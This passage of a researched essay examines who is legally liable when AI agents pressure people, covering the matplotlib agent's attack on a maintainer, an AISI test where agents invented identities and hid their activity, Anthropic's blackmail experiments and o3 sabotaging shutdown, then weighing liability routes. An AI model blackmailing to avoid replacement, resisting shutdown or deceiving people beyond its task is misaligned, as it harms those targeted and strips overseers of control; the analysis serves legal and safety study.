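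But this evidence mostly shows that software wrote and published the article. A human could have suggested it in a single line, and the activity record would look the same. Shambaugh's evidence that no human did so is the operator's denial and the agent's own statement that guidance came only afterwards. He also argues that someone running the agent to provoke people would probably not have had it apologise and then attack nobody else. The operator, though, is anonymous and had a reason to play down their part. They could message the agent throughout the 59 hours and may have made up the personality file, and outsiders have seen logs only of the agent's actions on GitHub.

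Other observers questioned from the start whether the agent had acted on its own. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but noted that an operator could easily prompt one to do it. A reader of the security writer Bruce Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) commented that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt, and that an AI can no more take responsibility than a typewriter can. Humans are also commonly involved in what supposedly independent agents do. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

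The agent in the matplotlib case probably coerced Shambaugh without instruction, but his 75% estimate is an informed guess by the victim. It is also unclear who wrote "Don't stand down" in the agent's personality file. OpenClaw's standard version of the file invites the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when the line had been added. If the operator wrote it, the attack was a foreseeable result of a careless choice. If the agent wrote it, its character may have drifted in a direction that nobody chose. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere in between, because some lines in the file contain very human spelling mistakes and others look machine-written.

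### Invented colleagues

AISI's incident leaves much less doubt about who was in control, because the institute ran the agents itself and could review their actions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine evaluation in which seven models each had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

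Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and went beyond its task in nine of those 43, or about one in five. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not independent and are a poor basis for estimating a rate.

That agent wanted an open-source project to accept a harmful change, which it thought would help it solve the challenge. Like Rathbun, it needed a maintainer's approval and began by researching the people who could give it. It then created several false identities to press the maintainer to approve the change, rather than attacking the maintainer as Rathbun had. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent other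 people messages and files to persuade them to run harmful code.

The maintainer refused. A member of the public was suspicious of one of the files and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

Inventing supporters combines deception with social pressure. A volunteer who turns down one stranger may hesitate when several people seem to want the same thing, because refusing would disappoint all of them. But the pressure disappears once the volunteer realises that the supporters don't exist. Rathbun's attack was more durable. It appeared under the agent's usual name, and Shambaugh knew that an AI had written it, but knowing this did not remove it from the internet.

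### How far the test conditions explain it

AISI asks for caution in interpreting the incident because its own choices made the behaviour easier. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks. The public cannot buy the models in that configuration. However, the filters might not have stopped the pressure on the maintainer, since a friendly message from an invented colleague doesn't look much like a cyberattack.

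There was also a mistake in the instructions. In a number of runs, an error in the task description led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. The effect resembles Anthropic's fictional office, but nobody at AISI had intended it, and operators everywhere give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible as described. The error can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed. (Replays of the incident in October 2026 bear on how much different rules would have helped.)

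Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI explains that it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. It was relying on the models to understand an unstated limit, as an employer would trust a human tester not to invent colleagues to pressure a stranger, even without a written rule.

Although the agents had live internet access, AISI cannot say when they understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed the situation was fictional. It describes the evidence so far as mixed. The distinction made no difference to the maintainer, but it matters a good deal for predicting what agents will do in ordinary jobs, because an agent that mistakes real people for characters in an exercise needs a different remedy from one that knows they are real and pressures them anyway.

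The agents were active from 25 July until 28 July, when AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The staff shut down every run within about an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time, but has since begun to introduce it. It is also tightening internet access and working with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to arrange an independent review.

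### The story of the emails and the board

A third account, if confirmed, would be the most important. *Rogue agents and shadow AI* (Bellan, 2026), an article on the technology site TechCrunch, cites Barmak Meftah, a partner at the investment firm Ballistic Ventures, who said that an employee tried to stop an AI agent from doing what it had been trained to do. In his account, the agent searched the employee's inbox, found inappropriate emails, and threatened to forward them to the board of directors.

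This would be blackmail in the narrow sense, committed by an agent in ordinary use. Meftah said the agent did it because it believed it was protecting the user and the company.

The story is unverified. Meftah did not claim to have witnessed the event, and his firm invests in companies that sell protection against this kind of incident. The published version does not name the employee, the company or the agent, quote any messages, or report the outcome. It also closely resembles Anthropic's experiment, which had been famous for half a year by then. The resemblance could mean that the experiment predicted real behaviour well, or that people retold the experiment until it became a story about a real event. Until someone produces a record, the story is weak evidence that such blackmail has happened, although the experiments make it believable.

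Other incidents in 2026 affected outsiders without putting pressure on anyone. The episodes at OpenAI and Meta recounted in Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) were break-ins to computer systems. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, told to invent practice tasks on random web pages, sent the police a made-up witness account of a homicide. The police system flagged it as spam, and Anthropic disclosed the incident in October. The tip could have hurt somebody, but it contained no demand. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public, independently confirmed case of an agent blackmailing someone on its own initiative.

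### When a human wants the extortion

People have already used AI to commit extortion. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal then threatened to publish the data, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude helped decide which data to take, analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic banned the accounts when it discovered the operation.

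Claude may have done as much of the work here as the agent did in the matplotlib case, but here a person wanted the victims to pay, expected to receive the money and could go to prison for it. Becker's formula applies to that person without adjustment, however hard he may be to catch. Rathbun's operator, if the account is true, had no comparable stake in whether Shambaugh gave in. Anthropic could also act against the criminal because his work passed through its service, whereas Rathbun's operator had split the agent's activity among several companies so that none of them could see all of it.

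| Case | Form of leverage | Did a human ask for the pressure? | Outcome | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib, February 2026 | Public attack on reputation | Probably not; the operator denies it | Code refused; some readers believed the attack | Shambaugh refused; the account went silent after the operator came forward |
| AISI test, July 2026 | Social pressure from invented people | No | Harmful change refused; no real-world harm found | The maintainer refused; AISI ended the runs |
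| Story told to TechCrunch, January 2026 (unverified) | Threat to send private emails to the board | No, according to Meftah | Unknown | Unknown |
| Extortion using Claude Code, reported August 2025 | Threat to publish stolen data | Yes | Data stolen from at least 17 organisations | Anthropic banned the accounts |

In both documented cases of agents acting on their own, the target was a software maintainer, probably because maintainers work in public, strangers can contact them freely, and a programming agent needs their approval. Maintainers are also used to refusing people, and a volunteer can't lose a salary for saying no. An employee told by his manager to cooperate with the company's new agent would be in a weaker position, particularly if the agent could read his mail.

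Neither agent had a damaging secret to use. Shambaugh asks what an agent could have made him do if it had found one. The models in Anthropic's experiment did have such a secret. The real cases therefore show agents choosing to press people with fairly weak leverage, but they provide little evidence of how people would respond to stronger leverage.

Both attempts also failed, but that may reflect how such cases become known more than how often they work. A maintainer who accepts a change to end a quarrel has no reason to announce it, and one who believes the invented colleagues are real won't know there is anything to report. An employee who gives in to an agent holding his emails has good reason to keep quiet. AISI learned what its agents had done because it ran the machines and kept the records. Shambaugh could publish a full account because the agent had found nothing he needed to hide.

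## The view that existing law works by holding people and companies responsible

Rathbun's operator chose to let it publish without review, and AISI chose to give its agents access to the open internet. On the first of the three views, those choices matter more than anything the agents decided, because a court can hold the people who made those choices responsible. On this view, an agent is a tool or a product, and whoever makes or uses a dangerous one should pay for the damage.

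### Why the agent's intentions may not matter

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) gives the fullest legal version of this argument. Ayres and Balkin accept that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. If liability always depended on intention, a company could avoid liability by handing a job to a program.

Courts already have two ways of dealing with minds they cannot inspect. Sometimes they ascribe an intention, as when they treat a person who knows that his act is substantially certain to injure someone as having intended the injury. At other times they ignore intention and compare what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and the people who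 design, train and deploy it would owe reasonable care.

A company could then be liable for what an agent does on its behalf, for training or supervising the agent badly, or for hosting a program that it should know is likely to hurt someone. Ayres and Balkin argue more generally that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human with software.

Ayres and Balkin also explain why some laws take a wrongdoer's state of mind into account. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online-threat cases to show that the defendant understood the effect of his words, because a looser rule would frighten people out of lawful speech. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the benefit of that rule. Their argument is persuasive when the penalty is damages but weaker when it is prison,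 because the defendant would then be a human engineer or manager, who has liberty to lose.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, reaches a similar conclusion more bluntly. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* quotes his promise to resist "this anthropomorphising of these tools". Ferguson also claimed that audit trails had shown that supposedly runaway systems were following their instructions. This is doubtful as a general claim, since nobody told AISI's agents to invent colleagues, and some of Anthropic's models committed blackmail after the researchers had told them not to. But the case for holding companies responsible doesn't depend on Ferguson's claim, because Ayres and Balkin reach the same conclusion about harms that nobody requested.

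Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has predicted that developers would train their agents more carefully if they expected to pay for the agents' misconduct. "At the end of the day, they're a product", he told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Hawley had already co-sponsored the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would let people harmed by an AI system bring product liability claims under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

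Hawley's prediction helps answer the problem with Becker's formula, which is that an agent can choose the act while a company bears the penalty. The company chose earlier which model to use, which mailboxes to connect and whether anyone would check outgoing messages. A penalty can influence those choices even if the agent is indifferent to it. Anthropic's experiments suggest such choices matter a great deal, since a few added instructions prevented most of the blackmail.

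### An office agent threatens an executive

Suppose a company in California runs an office agent built on another firm's model. An IT manager gives it access to all company email and tells it to keep a software project on schedule. An executive decides to cancel the project. The agent finds evidence that he is having an affair and tells him it will inform his wife and the board unless he changes his mind. Nobody else at either firm wanted the threat or knew about it. The executive refuses, and the agent sends the evidence. He loses his marriage and his job, and a doctor diagnoses him with depression.

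| Legal route | Who might face it | What the accuser must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal extortion | The company, its staff or the developer | A threat made with intent to obtain something of value | No human intended the threat |
| Negligence | The company or the developer | Carelessness that foreseeably caused a loss the law compensates | Courts restrict claims for distress or lost income alone |
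| Product liability | The developer | A defect that caused the harm | The same limits on losses; possible changes by the operator |
| Vicarious liability | The company | A wrong by someone acting for the company | A tool commits no wrong of its own |
| Defamation | Whoever published the statement | A false and damaging statement to a third party, with some degree of fault | The affair was real |

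### Criminal extortion and the missing intent

California defines extortion as obtaining property or something else of value through the wrongful use of force or fear, and threatening to expose a secret can count as using fear. The executive refused, so the likely charge would be attempted extortion.

A demand to revive a project might not be blackmail under English law, even if a human made it, because the offence requires the person to act with a view to gaining money or other property, or with intent to make someone lose it. New York's offence of coercion fits better because it covers using the threat of exposure to make someone do something they have a right not to do.

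Even if the demand qualifies, prosecutors still need somebody who intended the threat. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines this problem, mainly under English law. The agent isn't a legal person and has no mind that criminal law recognises. Krook concludes that when the user asked for something lawful and the developer did not foresee the crime, all three escape conviction. He considers this outcome unjust to the victim and useless as a deterrent.

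In each of five scenarios, Krook assesses the liability of four parties: the user, the agent, the developer and any human the agent hires. By his count, only one of the 20 results is clear liability, for a user who deliberately orders a crime. Ten depend on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and nine end without liability. Five of those nine are for the agent, which he counts once in every scenario, so the tally makes the liability gap look somewhat larger than it is. The tally also doesn't measure how often each scenario happens.

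Under an old rule, a person who commits a crime through someone who doesn't know what he is doing is guilty of that crime. Krook cites the case of a husband, Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple, which she innocently passed to their child. The child died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder. The rule would cover a person who ordered an agent to blackmail someone, but it doesn't cover the executive's case, because neither the IT manager nor anyone at the developer had a guilty purpose.

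Prosecuting the company doesn't solve this. English law, as Krook describes it, traditionally requires a guilty mind in a senior person who represents the company's "controlling mind and will". American federal courts can attribute a more junior employee's intent to the company, but an employee must still have had that intent. If the chief executive read the first threatening message after it was sent, liked its effect and let the threat stand, prosecutors would have a human participant.

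Krook proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for users who run agents with commonly known dangers. He compares this to the liability that the keeper of a dangerous animal can face under Britain's Animals Act 1971. The comparison suits blackmail fairly well, because published tests have made agents' tendency to blackmail known. He also borrows an Australian idea called systems intentionality, which treats a company's systems and policies as evidence of its state of mind. A company that connected an agent to every mailbox, told it never to give up and checked nothing might then count as reckless. But extortion requires more than recklessness, so a legislature would have to create a lesser offence.

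Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, suggest a more direct solution. Courts would treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to people or institutions, without making the system a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker lists developers, deployers, integrators and users as the parties who might be held responsible. Attributing the conduct this way would supply the missing intent, but it could also make the IT manager guilty of extortion when he never wanted anyone threatened. Fining his employer on that basis is easier to justify than sending him to prison.

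### Negligence and the problem of the loss

Negligence doesn't require a guilty purpose, but the executive would have to show that the company or the developer owed him a duty of care, breached it, and foreseeably caused him a loss. Krook thinks such claims will often fail on foreseeability, because an agent makes many decisions that its user could not have predicted.

Blackmail is easier to foresee than most harms from AI agents, because Anthropic published its results in June 2025 and journalists reported them widely. A company that later gave an agent access to everyone's email, when the job required only a project calendar, could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. The Star's *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* (2026) reports a similar opinion from legal scholars, who think liability would be clear where executives understood the predicted risks of their models.

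The type of loss the executive suffered is a bigger obstacle. American courts readily compensate people for physical injury and damaged property, but they restrict negligence claims for lost income or distress alone. His depression might qualify under some states' rules, but his damaged reputation probably wouldn't. He also worked for one of the defendants, and workers' compensation generally replaces negligence suits against an employer for injuries at work. He might do better suing the developer, although its lawyers would reply that his employer had connected the mailboxes.

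These limits would help a human blackmailer much less, because courts allow wider claims for deliberate wrongs and can compensate intentionally inflicted severe distress even without a physical injury. The absence of intent therefore weakens the civil claim as well as the criminal case. Ayres and Balkin's presumption would help the executive, because a court that treated the agent as intending the foreseeable result could then assign that intention to the company. But the presumption is a proposed change to the law, so it isn't evidence that existing law already works.

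### Is the agent a defective product?

The executive could also claim that the developer sold a badly designed product. In many American states, a court would compare the risks and benefits of the design and ask whether a reasonable alternative was available. Anthropic's research on training would be useful evidence because it describes methods that sharply reduced blackmail, and a developer that ignored those methods would have to explain why.

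Courts have started to accept such claims against AI companies. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward in 2025. The ruling decided only that the case could continue. The case also concerned a teenager's death, a kind of loss that product liability has always covered. The executive, however, would face the same objections as in negligence.

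The developer might also blame the operator for changing the product. Krook notes that American plaintiffs may have to show that nobody substantially altered the product after sale. He is discussing users who defeat a model's safeguards, but a developer could try the same argument about an operator who puts "Don't stand down" in a personality file. The argument should be weaker in that case, since operators are supposed to write instructions and a safe office agent ought to remain safe when given an ordinary one.

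### Can the company answer for the agent as it would for an employee?

If a human assistant had sent the threat, the executive could try to make the company pay through vicarious liability. Employers often escape this liability when an employee was pursuing their own ends, which lawyers call a frolic. A company can't easily use that defense for software. Dickinson Wright points out that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.

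A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answer, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. That chatbot was doing its assigned job of informing customers, whereas an office agent that threatens an executive is doing something nobody assigned it to do.

Calling the agent an instrument also creates a problem for the victim. Vicarious liability makes one party responsible for another's wrong, but an instrument commits no wrong. The executive would therefore have to prove that the company itself was careless or meant him harm, just as he would if a machine had crushed his hand. Ayres and Balkin avoid this problem by treating the program like a human agent and applying objective standards to its conduct. Their version helps victims more than Ferguson's does,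 although both men's remarks and the law review article identify the same defendants.

### Defamation and true secrets

Defamation requires a false statement, and the affair was real. The original threat also went only to the executive, so it didn't damage his reputation with anyone else. He might sue for the disclosure of private facts instead, but in most American states that claim requires wide publicity, and telling his wife and a few directors probably isn't enough.

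Defamation law is more useful against an agent that invents things, as Rathbun did. A private person who sues must usually prove that the publisher was at least negligent, while a public figure must prove actual malice, meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for actual malice in a language model. They would instead ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model and filtering its output, and whether a human who passed the statement on had checked it.

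That division is harder to apply when the agent publishes its own work. Any carelessness by Rathbun's operator lay in letting the agent post without review. Much of the article was opinion, such as the remark about a "little fiefdom", and opinions generally can't support a defamation claim. Shambaugh would have had to rely on the details the agent made up.

An early case shows that negligence can be hard to prove. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, finding among other things that he had not shown that the company was negligent.

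### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, including a firm that customised another company's model.

Defendants keep their other defences, and can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was also at fault. The statute doesn't create a new right to sue or widen the kinds of loss that courts compensate. It concerns claims by injured plaintiffs, so it doesn't help prosecutors.

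The effect of AB 316 will depend on how strictly courts separate autonomy from foreseeability. A company can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, and a good lawyer can often turn the first argument into the second. Published experiments make it hard to argue that blackmail was unforeseeable. The argument would be stronger for a form of pressure that no one had seen before, as the invented colleagues may have been when AISI ran its test.

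### The European directive and damaged reputations

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not prove that the developer was careless. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI systems. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

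However, the directive offers little remedy for damaged reputations. It compensates individuals for death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exclusions for professional property and data. According to its preamble, purely economic loss and privacy infringements do not by themselves give rise to liability.

Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. If the executive lived in Europe, his diagnosis of depression could therefore support a claim against the developer, including for income he lost because of the illness. A colleague who lost his job and reputation but stayed healthy would have no claim under the directive, even if the same agent had treated him the same way. He would have to rely on national law, which the directive leaves in place for other kinds of claim.

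His employer would usually fall outside the directive too, because it is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain rather than businesses that only use a product. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that directly addresses the problem of intent, but only for hacking. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional or knowing conduct. Dickinson Wright observes that such conduct is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

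The AI Agent Accountability Act would hold operators and developers to different standards. According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either from committing hacking offences.

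"Had reason to know" is close to a negligence standard, which is low for an offence that Murphy says could send executives to prison. The operator's standard, as MeriTalk summarises it, requires the agent to be reckless, which is difficult to apply because recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a risk. Hawley himself says users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", which is easier to apply because it concerns a human decision.

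The bill would not cover the executive's case, because the agent had permission to read the mail. The existing hacking law includes an extortion offence for threats to reveal information taken from a computer without authorisation, so the bill might apply if the agent had broken into the executive's private account. But the obvious mistake for an employer is to give an agent too much access, and an agent with more access is less likely to need to hack anything.

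The bill had not become law by early December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes AI rules as work for the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, and notes President Trump's resistance to anything that might hinder the industry. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest but calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

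Plaintiffs are meanwhile suing under existing laws. Dickinson Wright reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's hacking statute, arguing that the company can't avoid the consequences by saying that "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting the suit.

### Would strict rules punish careful firms?

Companies that take precautions may fear paying anyway for an agent's unpredictable behaviour. Ferguson himself once made a related objection, in a dissent that Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC*. Two years earlier, when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, Ferguson warned that punishing the maker of a general-purpose tool for what customers might do with it would discourage innovation. That objection is reasonable when a customer chooses the wrongdoing, but when an agent blackmails someone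 unasked, no customer has made that choice, and the developer and operator were in the best position to prevent it.

Most of the rules above also give careful companies a defence. Negligence law excuses a company that took reasonable precautions, American design-defect claims usually require a reasonable alternative design, and the Hawley-Murphy bill's standard for developers refers to reasonable safeguards. AB 316 does not remove these defences. The complaint properly applies to strict liability. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress at the September hearing to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

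Some invented figures show what strict liability would cost a careful company. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of coercing someone, and each incident does $500,000 of harm, so that the expected harm is $500 a year. Having a person approve sensitive messages costs $150 a year and prevents 80% of incidents. The remaining expected harm is $100. If every victim sues and recovers in full, the yearly costs are as follows:

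| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $150 for precautions | $500 in damages |
| Strict liability | $150 for precautions and $100 in damages | $500 in damages |

The careful company pays $100 more under strict liability, but it still pays half as much as the careless one. Under negligence, the victims would bear that $100, although they had no say in how the company used the agent. Strict liability also affects whether a company uses the agent at all. If the agent earns $200 a year before these costs, a careful company gains $50 under negligence, even though its victims lose $100. Under strict liability it would lose $50, so it would not use the agent.

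The objection is stronger when the agent's benefits go mostly to people other than the company. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may abandon a useful product. Ayres and Balkin favour negligence for defamation partly to avoid discouraging useful innovation. The case for requiring personal fault is much stronger for criminal penalties, since an executive can't treat a prison term as a business expense.

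The calculation also assumes that every victim sues, but people with secrets have good reason not to. If only one in five sued, and each recovered in full, the careless company would expect to pay $100 a year. That is less than the $150 for precautions, so a company that cared only about cost would skip them under either rule.

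## The view that duties and sanctions must reach the agent itself

Even if every victim sued, liability for companies would have another weakness, because the people who run an agent may be careful and still not know what it is trying to do. Some legal scholars conclude that the law should act on the agent as well as on the people behind it.

### What careful people may not know

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, ask what would happen if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage and a court could hold only Wal-Mart liable. The company should pay if a manager ordered the killing, or if better hiring or supervision could easily have prevented it. But a company usually can't learn what an employee privately intends or watch everyone all the time. The employee knows his own plans and can prevent the murder by not committing it, but he would face no legal penalty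 if the law could reach only the company.

An agent's aims are hard to know partly because no single person chooses them. The developer trains the model to behave well and separately rewards it for solving problems, which Arbel and colleagues think also makes it more likely to pursue goals persistently. The agent then interprets the user's request in light of that training, the developer's standing instructions and whatever it finds while working. In the California example, the IT manager only asked the agent to keep a project on schedule. He could have read every message before the agent sent it, but then the agent would have saved him little work.

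Arbel and colleagues go too far in claiming that making the human pay deters nothing when nobody could practicably have prevented the harm. As the earlier figures for strict liability showed, a company that must pay for every harm may stop using an agent whose harms cost more than it earns, even if the company can't predict any of them. Their argument is better suited to owners who are dead, abroad or unable to pay, and to agents so profitable that companies will keep using them anyway. In those cases, a sanction that the agent itself tried to avoid would add some deterrence.

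Salib draws a similar lesson from Anthropic's blackmail experiments. The models followed their own incentives, so he suggests that the law should create incentives for AI systems, perhaps by placing legal duties on them as it does on corporations. He and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also helped write the two most detailed proposals below, so these are not independent endorsements of the idea.

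### Legal duties without rights

The most modest proposal gives agents only duties. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey a broad set of laws, including the core of criminal law, and to refuse illegal orders from operators. Older plans for building law into software involved translating a few rules into code. Current models can read a statute in ordinary English, so a much wider range of laws is usable.

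A duty on the agent could be useful even if nobody can punish the agent for breaching it. It would give developers a standard to train towards, and regulators could keep an agent out of sensitive work until it passed compliance tests. The duty could also help with the gap in criminal intent, because a court could rule that an agent's threat broke the law without first finding a human who intended it.

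The agent in Anthropic's scenario would lose nothing by breaking such a duty, so the proposal depends on training the agent to obey even when it has nothing to lose. Some evidence suggests this is possible. Newer Claude models stopped blackmailing in the test after Anthropic changed their training, although this may be partly because they recognised the test. A rule in the instructions was less effective, and blackmail continued in 37% of runs.

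The bigger problem is that the law permits a good deal of pressure. Claude Sonnet 3.6's email to Johnson's wife made no demand, and an agent could send much the same message without the lies. Most of Rathbun's article about Shambaugh was opinion. Even a demand to revive a cancelled project might fall outside the English offence of blackmail. An agent that follows the law could do all of this, so an employer would still need stricter rules of its own.

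### Assets an agent can lose

A different approach is to give the agent property that a court can take away. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) finds a precedent in maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is in another country or hidden behind shell companies. A court can therefore arrest the ship itself, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. If the owner doesn't appear and pay, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to satisfy the claim.

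Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harmed someone, the victim would have no person to sue. A court could instead seize the agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

A digital peculium is a fixed sum set aside for an AI agent to trade with, which the agent's victims could claim against. The name comes from Roman law, where a *peculium* was a fund that the head of a household owned but let a slave or a child manage. People who had dealt with the slave could generally claim against the head of the household, up to the fund's value.

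A peculium can compensate a victim whatever the agent wants, but it deters the agent only if the agent has a use for the money. A Roman slave could sometimes buy his freedom with his peculium, which gave him a strong reason to protect it. Arbel and colleagues think AI agents would have a reason too, because an agent needs resources to pursue any goal, above all computing power, without which it can't run. An agent that plans well would therefore avoid losing those resources, even if it felt no fear.

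They add that agents already adapt to costs and obstacles in their surroundings. This alone is weak support, since they note that *E. coli* bacteria also change course to avoid toxins, and nobody could deter bacteria with a fine. The agent must also connect a threat it sends today with a judgment months later. (Experiments on how agents respond to penalties test this more directly.)

In the California example, the deterrent might work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent has $10,000 it needs for its project and expects a one in four chance of losing all of it if it blackmails the executive. The expected loss is $2,500. If reviving the project is worth less than that to the agent's goal, the agent does better by accepting the cancellation.

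Johnson, however, was going to wipe his agent at five o'clock. It would have no use for the fund after that, so the prospect of losing the fund couldn't deter it. The fund could even make blackmail more attractive, because if the threat succeeded, the agent would keep its $10,000 as well as its existence.

One possible solution is to pass the fund to a successor with the same goals unless the agent misbehaves. The agent would then have something to lose even though it would not be there to spend the money. But this helps only if the agent sees its successor's success as an acceptable substitute for its own, and Anthropic's models still resorted to blackmail when the replacement shared their goals.

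### What counts as one agent

The question of successors is part of the wider problem of deciding what counts as the same agent. A court can identify the person it is punishing, but an AI agent can run as many copies at once, and its operator can replace the underlying model while keeping the agent's memory and accounts.

Arbel and colleagues explain why this matters with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins instead share every aim and don't mind which of them achieves it, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, or hand Betty her money before a court can take it. To deter them, the law must treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, although there are two bodies in both.

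Two kinds of identification are therefore necessary. Thin identity ties each action by an AI system to a human who can answer for it. A victim needs this to sue anyone, so the view that people and companies should pay also depends on it. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that a sanction affects whatever made the choice.

In Rathbun's case, thin identity would have let Shambaugh find out who ran the account. Thick identity is harder to establish, because the operator switched between several companies' models while the account and the personality file stayed in place. Deleting one of the models would have removed only part of what produced the article, and closing the account would have left the personality file, which anyone could copy.

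It is also unclear what an AI model would treat as its own survival. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Arbel and colleagues report that models which already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. They take this to suggest that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. If so, a blackmailing copy might accept its own deletion as long as the others carried on, and punishing it alone would deter nothing. But if a copy cared only about its own success, a court could not deter it by punishing the others.

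Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the puzzle by creating the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a new kind of company owned by humans and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would record its owners, and every action on its behalf would carry a digital signature that other parties could check.

The owner would give the master key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other AI systems. One might inspect network settings but not change them, while another might spend up to $100. Anything done with a valid permission would count as the company's own action, so the company could not blame a rogue AI system. The signature would solve thin identity because it could be traced to the registered owners.

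Thick identity is supposed to emerge from self-interest. Managers that gave broad powers to a system with different goals could lose the company's money, so they would share control only with systems they trusted and monitor the rest. Managers that chose badly would run out of money and computing power. The surviving companies would tend to behave like single agents with consistent goals, and nobody would have to determine how many AI systems each contained.

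This could help with some kinds of blackmail. A manager that stood to lose the company's funds would have a reason to check its subordinates' outgoing mail, and could do so as fast as they wrote it. But Johnson's agent would itself have been the manager, and Johnson was about to replace it with a new model, under which the company would have survived. Arbel and colleagues admit that an AI system may care about its own existence apart from the company's, and may therefore resist shutdown. They also note that a human owner could withdraw all the money and close the company, so the assets are less secure for the AI than they look.

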